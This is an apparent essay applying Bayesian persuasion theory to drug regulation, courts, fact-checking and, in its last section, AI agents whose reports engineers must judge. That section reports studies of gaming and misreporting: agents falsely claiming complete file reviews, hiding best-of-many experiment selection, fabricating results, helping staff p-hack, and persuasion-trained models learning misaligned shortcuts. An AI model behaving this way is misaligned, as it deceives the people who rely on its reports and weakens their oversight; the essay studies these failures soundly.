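An announced standard also has to be believable. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA's return to reliability* describes a July 2026 meeting about Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where FDA and the company disagreed over the statistical plan and which endpoint to focus on. The company's chief executive had believed the agency supported its plan. The outside advisers voted 9 to 3 against approval. A company that can't predict what will count as success is in a situation closer to the one in which neither side commits.

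### Standards that change during research

A regulator who has committed to a fixed standard can do better by lowering it when the company is about to give up. In the example, the company stops testing when the posterior falls to 0.15, and the regulator learns nothing more. If he lowers the standard from 0.988 to 0.95 at that point, the company continues until the posterior falls to about 0.12. For some of these drugs, the posterior recovers to 0.95, which is high enough for him to gain from approving them. His gain rises from 15.8 to about 17.4 per 100 drugs. The company has no reason to let its evidence deteriorate on purpose, because the results are public.

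McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, proves that the regulator's best rule lowers the approval standard gradually. The standard stays fixed until the company is about to quit. The regulator then lowers it just enough to keep the company going, and lowers it again each time the evidence reaches a new low. He never raises it when the evidence recovers. The project ends when a further concession isn't worth making.

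Drugs with long, difficult development histories are therefore likely to be approved in error more often than drugs that succeed quickly. In the example, about 1 percent of drugs approved at the original standard are useless, compared with 5 percent of those approved after the concession.

McClellan finds an equilibrium that leads to the same outcome as the rule even when the regulator is free to go back on a concession if the evidence improves. He also thinks it reasonable to assume that the FDA can commit, since it deals with many drugs and companies would stop trusting it if it broke its word on one.

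Private information makes the problem harder, because a company often knows things from laboratory and animal work that the regulator doesn't. The regulator would like to set a lower standard for promising drugs, but then every company would say its drug was promising. When companies with promising drugs are confident enough, McClellan's solution is a fast track with a penalty. A company that claims to have a promising drug gets a low initial standard and a failure line. If the evidence falls to that line, the drug isn't rejected, but the standard jumps above its initial level. Both kinds of company dislike this penalty, but one with a doubtful drug expects to face it more often, so it prefers to tell the truth and take the ordinary route. The regulator can therefore tell the two kinds of company apart without any payments.

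### When the regulator fixes one of the phases

Drug development also comes in phases, and a regulator may dictate one phase while the company designs another. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) studies a sender who chooses the first experiment and a receiver who sees the results of that experiment and of later ones that the sender can't alter. The sender knows in advance what the later experiments will be, so she designs the first around them.

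Suppose the regulator requires a final trial that passes every working drug and 20 percent of useless ones. The company can offset this requirement by screening less strictly in its early research. With a prior of 0.3 and q = 0.9, it designs that research so that, out of 100 drugs, all 30 working ones and about 17 of the 70 useless ones enter the final trial. The trial passes the 30 and about 3.3 of the 17, so the posterior after a pass is 0.9. The company gets the same 33.3 approvals as it would with no required trial, and the regulator still gains nothing.

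If the required trial sometimes fails working drugs, the company can't undo the trial's effect so easily. Suppose the trial passes only 90 percent of them. The company's best plan, by a narrow margin, is then to make the early evidence so strong that a later failure wouldn't change the decision. It submits the 30 working drugs and only 0.4 useless ones, and the regulator approves them all and gains about 26. A regulator who insisted on a pass would get 27 working drugs and 3 useless ones, and gain nothing. I wouldn't base a policy on this, because early research always costs money and is never perfectly accurate. But it shows that a mandatory trial can't be judged apart from the optional research that comes before it.

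### What regulators see and what doctors see

A drug company has to persuade more than one receiver. The FDA decides whether the drug can be sold, and doctors then decide whether to prescribe it, largely from published articles. Doctors may not have seen every trial, even when the agency has.

Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, against the journal publications in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 in a form that Turner's group judged to convey a positive result, and reported 3 as negative or questionable. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, whereas FDA considered 51 percent of all 74 trials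 positive. The average benefit in the published articles was 32 percent larger than in FDA's reviews.

The doctors were like the naive buyer, who treats each result he sees as if it were the only one. Turner's group found that each drug was better than placebo in the FDA's data too, but by a smaller margin than in the journals.

In a 2022 follow-up in *PLOS Medicine*, Turner and others examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered half of them positive. Of the 15 others, journals accurately reported 7, a much higher share than for the older drugs, while the other 8 were missing or misdescribed. The benefit was exaggerated about half as much as for the older drugs. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from registration rules and how much from journals, lawsuits or changes in the companies.

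Merck's painkiller Vioxx is an example of how trial design and reporting can work together. A trial published in 2000 compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4 percent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen. The article suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, but nobody could check this from the results because the trial had no placebo group.

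In 2005 the journal's editors disclosed that the article had left out three further heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. The trial had stopped counting heart problems about a month earlier than stomach problems, which made the danger look smaller. The FDA already had the full count. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial against placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. The earlier trial's choice of comparator had left the danger ambiguous.

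### Registration and the duty to report

Trial registration directly addresses the missing results. A sponsor enters the trial and its primary endpoint in a public database, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, at about the time the trial begins. US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post results there within a year of completion.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 (41 percent) and either on time or late for 2,686 (64 percent). Companies, generally the sponsors with a drug to sell, were more likely to report on time than universities and other sponsors outside industry and government.

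The more recent data in Kaplan's study support the same conclusion, but less precisely. For studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, the average time to public posting of results exceeded the one-year limit. The average doesn't show how many sponsors were late, because a few very long delays could have raised it substantially.

When it works, registration lets doctors see how many trials were run, which the buyer in the last section could not see. A useless drug with a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding in one trial has about a 12 percent chance of at least one success in five. Under the draft guidance, FDA will consider all relevant trials when it reviews an application, and companies should submit conflicting as well as favorable evidence.

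Registration also shows when a sponsor changes a trial's endpoint, though it doesn't prevent the change. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab's changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*, an opinion piece about lung cancer drugs, gives several recent examples. Summit Therapeutics amended a large trial to promote progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies, from a secondary endpoint to a joint primary one. Merck amended two of its trials in the other direction, making overall survival the only primary endpoint. A sponsor may have good scientific reasons for such changes, but it makes them knowing more about its drug and its rivals than it did at the start.

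Summit's earlier application for the same drug, ivonescimab, shows that FDA can discount a trial's results when it can see the planned analysis, the one substituted for it and the trial population. The company sought approval for patients whose cancer had resisted previous treatment. FDA had told it beforehand that it would need a statistically significant gain in overall survival. The trial fell short of that, and the company relied on further survival analyses that it ran afterwards. FDA rejected the application. It treated the later analyses as exploratory and questioned whether the results applied to American patients, since 93 percent of the events behind the main finding had occurred in China.

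The harder case is a trial that gives the regulator no reason to discount its results. Suppose that of 100 new drugs, 30 are better than the best existing treatment, another 30 are better only than an older treatment that doctors no longer use, and 40 are better than neither. A company tests each drug against the older treatment in a trial that makes no errors. It registers every trial in advance, keeps to its endpoints and reports every result. Sixty drugs pass, but only half of them improve on what patients already get.

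This is the prosecutor's investigation again, with the same 30 good cases and 30 others mixed in. Its false positives come from the question the company chose to ask, so neither a smaller significance level nor a second trial of the same design would remove them. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that critics have faulted FDA for approving drugs tested against treatments Americans no longer use, and that even four trials can mislead if the comparator or endpoint is poor. They hope that reviewers with one trial to examine will look harder at its design, but they give no evidence that this happens.

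The draft guidance likewise warns that two identical trials can share the same flaw, and suggests that two different trials may be more persuasive. If one of the two compared the drug with the current treatment, the 30 drugs that beat only the old treatment would fail that trial. A regulator who accepts a single trial gives up that safeguard unless he agrees on the comparator with the company before the trial starts.

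## Competing senders and the receiver's own checks

A company that tests its drug only against an outdated treatment gives the regulator too little evidence, but a rival that sells a better drug has an incentive to run the missing comparison. A defense lawyer plays the same role in a courtroom.

### A second sender with the opposite aim

Suppose the defense lawyer wants as many acquittals as possible, whatever the truth, and can order any test. The prosecutor orders the blood-type test, which matches 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and the judge would convict all 60. The defense lawyer then orders a test that proves one of the 60 guilty. Only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, so the judge's posterior for them falls to 0.49 and he acquits them all. The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears one innocent defendant. That leaves 29 guilty among 58, and the judge convicts again. As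 long as any defendant's guilt is uncertain, one side can gain by ordering another test.

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2016), the senders choose their tests at the same time, so this exchange never takes place, but it does show which outcomes can last. A sender can add to the evidence but can't take away what the others have revealed, so an outcome is an equilibrium only if no sender would gain from a further test at any posterior it produces. The prosecutor has nothing to gain from a further test at a posterior of 0, or at 0.5 or more. The defense lawyer has nothing to gain below 0.5, or at 1, where no test can help. Both conditions hold only at 0 and 1, so the judge learns the truth about every defendant and is right 100 times in 100.

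With either lawyer alone, the judge would be right 70 times. The prosecutor would make the evidence less clear, and the defense lawyer would order no tests because the judge acquits by default.

In the general theorem, full revelation is the only equilibrium when some senders have exactly opposed interests and their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the receiver's belief. One opposed pair is enough, however many other senders there are. The theorem still holds if the senders see their test results privately and can withhold them, as long as they can prove what they found and the receiver sees which tests they ran.

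When competing senders want opposite decisions, a receiver with two choices learns which one is better for him, but he may not learn the exact state. Suppose the company wants the regulator to approve a drug that may be excellent, good, weak or harmful, and a rival wants him to reject it. In equilibrium, the regulator always learns whether he should approve, because if a result left him unsure, either the company or the rival would gain by resolving the doubt. He may not learn whether an approved drug is excellent or only good.

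### When competition brings more evidence

Opposed lawyers are a special case. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competing senders reveal at least as much information as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences, if the tests available to them are *Blackwell-connected*. This means that, whatever the others reveal, each sender can alone bring about any outcome more informative than what the others reveal. Without this condition, there are preferences for which competition reveals less than collusion.

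"No less informative" rules out a clear loss of information, but it doesn't mean that every receiver gains, because two sets of evidence can each be better for some decisions and worse for others.

To see how the condition can fail, suppose the decisive evidence is on a locked phone. One investigator has the phone, another knows the code, and both want convictions. Together they would win 30 convictions. Neither can change the outcome alone, so if each expects the other to do nothing, the judge may acquit everyone. If instead only the defense lawyer knows the code, the judge never sees the evidence.

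A weaker opponent can still help the judge. Suppose the defense lawyer sees the prosecutor's result and can then check only alibis, which clear half of the innocent defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is still the blood-type test. The alibis clear 15 of the 30 innocent defendants who match, so the judge convicts 45 people and decides 85 of the 100 cases correctly.

The judge would gain nothing from a rule requiring the alibi check in every case. The prosecutor would order a looser test that matched 60 innocent defendants as well as the 30 guilty. The check would clear 30 of the innocent, and the judge would convict the other 30 along with the guilty. The looser test would fail if a defense lawyer could choose whether to run the check. The lawyer would skip it, and the judge would acquit everyone because only 30 of the 90 matched defendants would be guilty.

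The equilibria also depend on timing. In *Collective Sampling* (2023), senders produce evidence over time, so each can deviate to only some of the more informative outcomes. The equilibria therefore include all those of the simultaneous game and possibly less informative ones. Correlation between the senders' tests matters less. The defense lawyer's test built on the prosecutor's, but Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that opposed senders typically reveal everything even if each must run a separate test whose errors are independent of the other's.

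If a second prosecutor replaces the defense lawyer, neither sender gains from revealing more once the posterior is 0 or at least 0.5, so every outcome between the blood-type test's 60 convictions and the DNA test's 30 is an equilibrium. If both order a DNA test, neither can undo what the other's test reveals. But both prefer 60 convictions and can settle there, so the judge may get the same information as he would from a single prosecutor.

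Senders who push different proposals are also rivals when the receiver can accept only one. A company whose trial leaves the regulator just willing to approve will lose to one whose evidence is a little stronger. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) reports Boleslavsky and Cotton's result that this leads to more disclosure than when the receiver can accept both proposals. In many cases the receiver gains more from the better evidence than he loses by giving up the second proposal.

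### Several AI advisers with different biases

In Yachbes and Tardos's model, the user can consult only one AI system. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several, none perfectly aligned with him. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will respond at any point in a conversation. This commitment represents training a model and releasing it with fixed weights. The user knows the rules, questions the models as he likes, and then acts. The providers care only about his action and the state.

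The main condition is that some mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) provider i's. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c

is within ε of u(a, y) for every action and every state.

Their example is a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each. Each model's payoff is the patient's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 0.7, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. Every model is heavily biased, but the average of the three payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. The 0.1 is the same for every drug, so ε is zero. If the third company has no model, the average of the other two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.15 for the first two drugs, and the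 benefit alone for the third. The smallest possible ε is then 0.075.

Suppose also that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to his best action. Then in every equilibrium the user gets at least what that adviser would have given him, minus 2ε. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the perfectly helpful conversation rule. If any provider did switch, the user would learn his best action and take it, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. Each provider's equilibrium payoff is therefore at least as high as its payoff from the perfectly helpful outcome, and the same is true of any weighted average of the providers' payoffs. The user's payoff is within ε of that average plus the constant in each of the two outcomes, so the total error is at most 2ε.

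The theorem does not apply to the two lawyers. Neither cares whether a verdict is right, so no mixture of their goals favors correct verdicts. Their rivalry reveals the truth anyway, so the theorem's condition, though sufficient for a good outcome, is not necessary.

Now suppose each lawyer values a correct verdict at 1 and a verdict for their own side at 2. The prosecutor would still want to convict innocent people, and the defense lawyer would still want to free guilty ones. But the average of their payoffs is a constant, plus 1 if the verdict is correct, so the theorem applies exactly and the judge always reaches the correct verdict.

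Opposite biases are not enough if the senders ignore each other, as Collina and colleagues also point out. If each lawyer chose tests as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor would order the blood-type test, the defense lawyer would order nothing, and the judge would be right 70 times.

In another version of the model, the user evaluates all the advisers in advance and then uses only the best one. The same bound holds, even if an aligned adviser could not lead him all the way to his best action. Gradwohl and colleagues also find that a receiver who listens to only one of two senders gets full information, but their model requires each sender to have some chance of being perfectly aligned with him.

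**Advisers with the same bias.** If every adviser leans the same way, so does every mixture of them, and the guarantee weakens or disappears. One of the paper's reasons for expecting the condition to hold is that developers try to match the user's goals and err in random directions, so their errors cancel. With two actions and two states, the paper's formula requires 254 advisers for a 95 percent chance that a simple average is within 0.1 of the user's payoff. This is a worst-case figure, but it assumes independent errors.

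Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well share errors. Suppose every adviser overvalues accepting a bad proposal by 0.2. Averaging their values does not reduce that error, however many advisers there are. Even with the best constant, ε is 0.1, so the theorem's bound on the user's loss is 0.2 per decision.

Letting the user choose one provider doesn't help either. In this model, providers care about what the user does and get nothing extra for being chosen. Two equally biased providers can both offer the prosecutor's test, and neither gains by offering a better one. If they cared only about earning a fee for being chosen, each would try to offer a more accurate test than the other until both tests fully revealed the truth.

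**Evidence for the condition.** Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models match a person's judgments more closely than any single model does. In one experiment, a language model with a fixed prompt stood in for the person and scored 1,000 moral scenarios. The advisers were 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best mixture had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single adviser. For average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 71 percent, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than the best single model did.

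These experiments measure average error, but the theorem requires the error to be small for every action in every state. A mixture could fit most scenarios well and still be badly wrong on the few that matter most.

The researchers also computed equilibria of small games in which the user picks the best of up to six advisers. His payoff always at least matched the bound and usually exceeded it. Going from one adviser to two usually improved his payoff significantly. However, the theory assumes that the providers play an equilibrium, and finding one is computationally hard even in simpler games. It also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from everything he hears. Collina and colleagues relax this second assumption only in part, by studying a user who reports his estimates honestly and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best to him.

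### Checks that the sender can offset

A receiver with only one sender can check claims himself. The simplest check catches some fraction of false claims at random, but in theory it may not help him at all.

Samad and Rentschler's *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking* uses the urn and payoffs from Fréchette and colleagues' experiment. The urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the sender wants the receiver to guess red. The sender commits to a reporting plan, and a fact-checker flags each false message with a fixed probability. The receiver sees the plan, the message and any flag.

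Without checks, the sender does best by calling half of the blue balls red. If the checker catches half of the false reports, she can call every blue ball red. Half of the false reports then go undetected, so the receiver is no better informed than before. Ederer and Min (2022) developed this theory, and Samad and Rentschler describe their paper as the only earlier work on fact-checking in Bayesian persuasion.

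The offset has a limit, because a sender can't misreport more than every blue ball. The table shows what the rules of the game imply if the sender adjusts her plan optimally, and what would happen if she kept calling half of the blue balls red:

| Chance that a false message gets a flag | Blue balls called red, best plan | Correct guesses, best plan | Correct guesses if she doesn't adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
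| 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 75% | 93% | 80% | 92% |

At 75 percent, she also does best to call about half of the red balls blue, since a flag on that report proves the ball is red.

A stricter receiver gains less from random checks. The prosecutor's best test lets three in seven false matches through, so she can offset any check that catches up to four in seven. When the regulator has q = 0.9, the drug company's best test passes only 5 percent of useless drugs, so the company can offset a check that catches up to 95 percent of them.

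Samad and Rentschler ran the game with 240 students at Utah State University, 60 at each of the four flag rates. Each student played 20 paid rounds in a fixed role, with a new partner each time. Senders did not lie noticeably more as checks became more likely. Receivers were more likely to guess red when the evidence for red was stronger, as the theory predicts. The researchers conclude that fact-checking helps after all and suggest that senders dislike lying.

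Some of these senders may instead have been commitment-blind, like those in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment who planned to say "red" whatever the color. Such senders can't lie any more than they already do. An aversion to lying and a failure to understand commitment would both leave the lying rate flat, but only the aversion gives the receiver a reason to expect honesty. Professional persuaders with years of practice may also adjust more than students do in 20 rounds.

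### Checks that the receiver pays for

A check works differently when the receiver decides whether to run it. Suppose the judge can find out the truth about any defendant himself, at a cost to him equal to 0.2 of a correct verdict. If the prosecutor's evidence leaves him at 0.5, checking saves him from error half the time, which is worth more than the cost. He checks, and she wins only the 30 convictions of guilty people. To stop him from checking, she has to bring his posterior up to 0.8, where the risk of error is no greater than the cost. She then wins 37.5 convictions:

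| Cost of a check, in correct verdicts | Posterior after a match | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 33.3 | 96.7 |

The judge gets better evidence because he can run a check, even though he never does. He doesn't need to commit to checking in advance, because he would want to check at any lower posterior. The lower the cost of checking, the more the prosecutor reveals. Matysková and Montes (2023) find the same kind of deterrence in a model where a single receiver can acquire more information at a cost.

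The effect of the receiver's check depends on what it reveals. The judge here pays to learn whether the defendant is guilty. In Felgenhauer's model, the receiver instead pays to learn how the sender designed her test, and a single public test then persuades nobody.

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, argue that the effect reverses with a large audience. In their model, a biased sender addresses many people, some of whom can check the facts more easily than others. People check when the public evidence leaves them unsure enough to make the effort worthwhile. The sender can publish proof or stay silent, and she must be willing to follow her announced policy once she knows the truth. Lukyanov and Safaryan claim that she publishes less informative evidence when checking is easier, because bold claims attract scrutiny.

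This preprint's argument has gaps. In its formula for the sender's payoff, she always does best when the public is certain of the truth, however easy checking is, so any reason to make the evidence less informative must come from the requirement that she be willing to follow her policy. The worked example is inconsistent about the equation for that requirement: it describes the same function both as highest at one half and as rising from one half to one. The claim may still be right for some audiences, but the deterrence result for a single receiver is better supported.

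### Who chooses what to check

A receiver often has time to check only part of what the sender tells him. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model, the sender makes claims about several aspects of the state and the receiver can check one of them. In the companion model, the sender chooses what to show.

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, turned the two models into laboratory games. The sender sees two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9. The receiver wants to accept if they add up to at least 11, which happens in 36 of the 81 possible cases, and the sender always wants him to accept. She tells him both numbers, and she may lie. He then sees one of the actual numbers, which he chooses in one game and she chooses in the other.

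Under his best rule in either game, the receiver accepts when at least one number is 7 or more. He wrongly accepts pairs such as 7 and 1 and wrongly rejects 6 and 5, making 15 mistakes in 81 cases. If he rejected everything, he would make 36 mistakes. If he checked one number at random and accepted whenever it matched the claim and the claimed total was high enough, a sender with a bad pair could exaggerate one number and be accepted half the time, so the receiver would make 22 mistakes on average.

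When the sender chooses which number to show, she shows the higher one, and the receiver only has to judge whether it is high enough. When the receiver chooses which to check, he does best to check the higher claim, even though the lie is usually in the lower one. If he always checked the lower claim, senders would exaggerate the other number instead.

Checking the higher claim works only if the receiver expects senders to lie in a particular way. In an example from the earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) consider a sender who reports 7 and 4, and a receiver who confirms the 7. If senders with bad pairs exaggerate just enough to reach 11, the true second number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he should reject. He can safely accept only if these senders spread their exaggerations over several totals. Both games have equilibria that give the receiver his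 best result without any promise from him, but both also have equilibria that are worse for him.

In the laboratory, senders who could choose which number to show usually showed the higher one and exaggerated the lower one. When receivers chose which number to check, senders still mostly exaggerated the lower number, but receivers checked less systematically and saw the higher number less often. Receivers' earnings were below the theoretical maximum in both games and did not differ significantly between them. A second set of sessions with different numbers gave similar results.

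Some senders with bad pairs admitted it. The receiver's most profitable strategy against the senders' actual behavior was one of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules, under which the receiver rejects anyone who admits to a bad pair and still requires a 7 from everyone else.

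## When an AI system selects the evidence

An engineer uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. The agent proposes a change, chooses which tests to run and summarizes the results, and the engineer accepts or rejects the change. The engineer is in the judge's position, and the agent is in the prosecutor's. A scientist who accepts or rejects a research agent's findings is also in the judge's position.

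The p/q formula applies to this engineer only under five conditions. The agent favors approval whether or not the change is good, can't fake results, and sticks to one way of selecting evidence. The engineer knows how the agent selects evidence, and his prior doesn't depend on the agent.

### Does the system favor approval?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, each one gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score is a person's approval, training favors whatever wins approval. This makes the system a sender with transparent motives, whether or not it has anything like a desire.

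In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a sender model with persuasion as its only reward. The model learned effective but misaligned shortcuts, and training could make it worse at detecting fabricated claims. Adding definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies to its instructions helped at first, but the model soon went back to the shortcuts as training continued.

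The pressure can also come from the user. An A/B test shows two versions of a product to random groups of customers. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes company staff who wanted positive results and an agent that sometimes helped them by *p-hacking*, or reworking the data until something looks significant. For example, it recommended dropping days with unfavorable results. Some staff asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. With an agent, each extra comparison takes almost no effort, and a useless product with a 2.5 percent chance of passing one comparison has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 independent ones.

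By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports no hidden or misrepresented experiments in two research projects that agents carried out. The researchers checked the raw model outputs and all the code. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Seven of 11 respondents had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught every case.

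So the bias probably varies with the task, the training and the user. But a weak bias can distort the choice of evidence as much as a strong one. The prosecutor who disliked wrongful convictions almost as much as she valued convictions ordered the same test as one who didn't care about the truth.

### What the reports leave out

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and report what their review covered. The tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Each set was short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

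Agents read every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. In their final reports on the other 774, they falsely claimed a complete review 409 times, didn't mention the unread files 213 times and disclosed them 152 times. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything.

For the engineer, a report that admits no gap is like a positive test result. If every complete review produces such a report, there are 988 of them, and 366 come from complete reviews. Reading one therefore raises his probability that the review was complete from 32 percent to only 37. The models differ a good deal:

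| Model | Complete reviews per 100 | Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | Chance that a review with no admitted gap was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 of 53 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 of 61 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 of 59 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 of 75 | 29% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 of 82 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 of 78 | 23% |

A sender who wanted to persuade a rational reader with a threshold of 0.5 would let at most 47 percent of incomplete reviews pass as complete. Across all the models, 80 percent passed as complete, so these reports would not persuade a reader who knew how unreliable they were.

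AI agents also run tests they don't disclose, like the company that showed its buyer one passing result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarizes a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed.

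Agents also often report false results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) graded 135 submissions from nine research agents, each working on problems from 15 scientific papers. In 85 submissions the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed to have completed work. The theory of verifiable evidence therefore doesn't cover an agent's written summary, which is closer to cheap talk.

The theory fits better if the engineer reads the tool-call log, the record that the surrounding software keeps of every command the agent runs. An agent can't easily fake a log it has no access to. The log also shows how many times the agent ran a test, much as trial registration lets doctors see how many trials were run.

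### A prior that depends on the system

A coding agent writes the changes it tests, so it affects how many are good, whereas the prosecutor doesn't decide how many defendants are guilty. Suppose that 30 percent of the changes the engineer used to see were good, and that the agent's tests pass every good change and three in seven bad ones. If only 10 percent of the agent's own changes are good, the posterior probability that a passing change is good is about 0.21. An engineer who still assumes 30 percent will accept every change that passes, which is about 49 in 100, and about 39 of those will be bad.

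Wording can also move the engineer's prior. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds *framing* to Bayesian persuasion. A framing is a message, such as a brand's slogan, that doesn't depend on the state but shifts the receiver's prior. He then updates the shifted prior on the evidence by Bayes' rule. If a confident opening paragraph raised the engineer's prior from 0.3 to 0.4, he would be in the position of the overoptimistic judge, who did worse with the prosecutor's evidence than without any. If it raised his prior to 0.5, the agent would need no tests to get him to accept.

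Dütting and colleagues show that framing is risky for a sender who can't change her test. A match on the prosecutor's blood-type test raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5, so if the framing lowers his prior from 0.30 to 0.29, he acquits everyone. If the prosecutor can redesign the test for the new prior, she still wins 59 convictions, down from 60.

The sender has to predict how people will interpret her words. The researchers gave two models and 55 people the slogan and description of a real clothing line and asked what kind of clothes a certain type of customer would expect. GPT-5.2's estimates came very close to the people's average, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the four possibilities in the same order as the people did. The test covered only one advertisement, but it suggests that a sender could try many phrasings on a model before showing one to anybody.

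### Is a fixed model committed?

The best argument that an AI system is committed to a reporting rule starts from its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior, which stay the same from one case to the next. A prosecutor who sees a disappointing result may be tempted to shade her report, but a model with fixed weights and settings gives each possible output the same probability whenever it gets the same input. Anyone can estimate those probabilities by running the model many times on cases with known answers, as Smyth and colleagues did with 20 runs per task. A judge can't test a prosecutor this way. Collina and colleagues' results on competing AI advisers and Yachbes and Tardos's bounds for a single adviser both depend on this kind of commitment.

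But a fixed rule can still be worthless to the receiver, as when a system endorses every change. Commitment helps the prosecutor because she chooses her test knowing that the judge will see its design and respond to it. Ordinary approval training instead scores one report at a time, using raters whose standards hardly change during training. When the results are bad, the report that hides them scores best, regardless of how this affects people's trust in the model's reports in general. A sender who hasn't committed has the same incentive to hide bad results, and training can build that tendency into the weights before the developer freezes them.

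The rule also depends on the input, and small changes in a request can matter a lot. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to check 50 files one at a time. With a plain request, none of them did so in any of 60 sessions. When the request mentioned a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time and Llama 3.3 70B 30 percent of the time. An explicit ban on reading the files in batches brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 100 percent and left GPT-4o at zero. Error rates measured with one wording may therefore be a poor guide to error rates with another. Even if the model is fixed, a user can run it five times and pass on the report he likes best.

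A fixed model is therefore committed to a reporting rule, but the engineer usually doesn't know what the rule is. Suppose that 30 changes in 100 are good and he needs a posterior of 0.5 to accept one. He assumes that the agent endorses every good change and three in seven bad ones, when in fact it endorses 80 percent of the bad ones. He accepts 86 changes, and only 35 percent of them are good. If he knew the true rate, he would reject them all, and the developer would have a reason to offer something better. Commitment protects him as the theory predicts only if somebody measures the rule on cases like his and tells him the result.

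### Experiments with models as senders and receivers

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one model try to change another's opinion on 475 debatable claims. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. A single message from the most persuasive sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved it 0.23 points on average, and three rounds of conversation moved it 1.27 points. With GPT-4o as the sender, the shifts were 0.06 points after one message and 0.62 after three rounds.

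These gains are hard to explain if the receiver is rational. Suppose it has an accurate prior and always picks the point on the scale nearest to its average estimate. Its estimates after seeing the evidence must average to its starting estimate, so the sender can gain only from rounding, by moving the receiver to estimates just high enough to round up. That gain is less than one point. A gain of 1.27 suggests that the receiver had the wrong prior or didn't update by Bayes' rule. The theory also requires the receiver to know the sender's rule, which this receiver had no way to know.

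Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 cases. Over three rounds, its gain against the receiver it had trained with rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Some of what it learned carried over to a different receiver, Mistral-7B, where its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with the better of two training methods. But changing the receiver made far more difference than training did, and even the untrained small model moved Mistral-7B further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

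*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender that knows the state, wants the receiver to accept, and can't make binding commitments. The sender instead describes its own honesty to the receiver. In the paper's example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance that the seller is lying. The buyer uses this figure to decide how far to trust the claim that the car is good.

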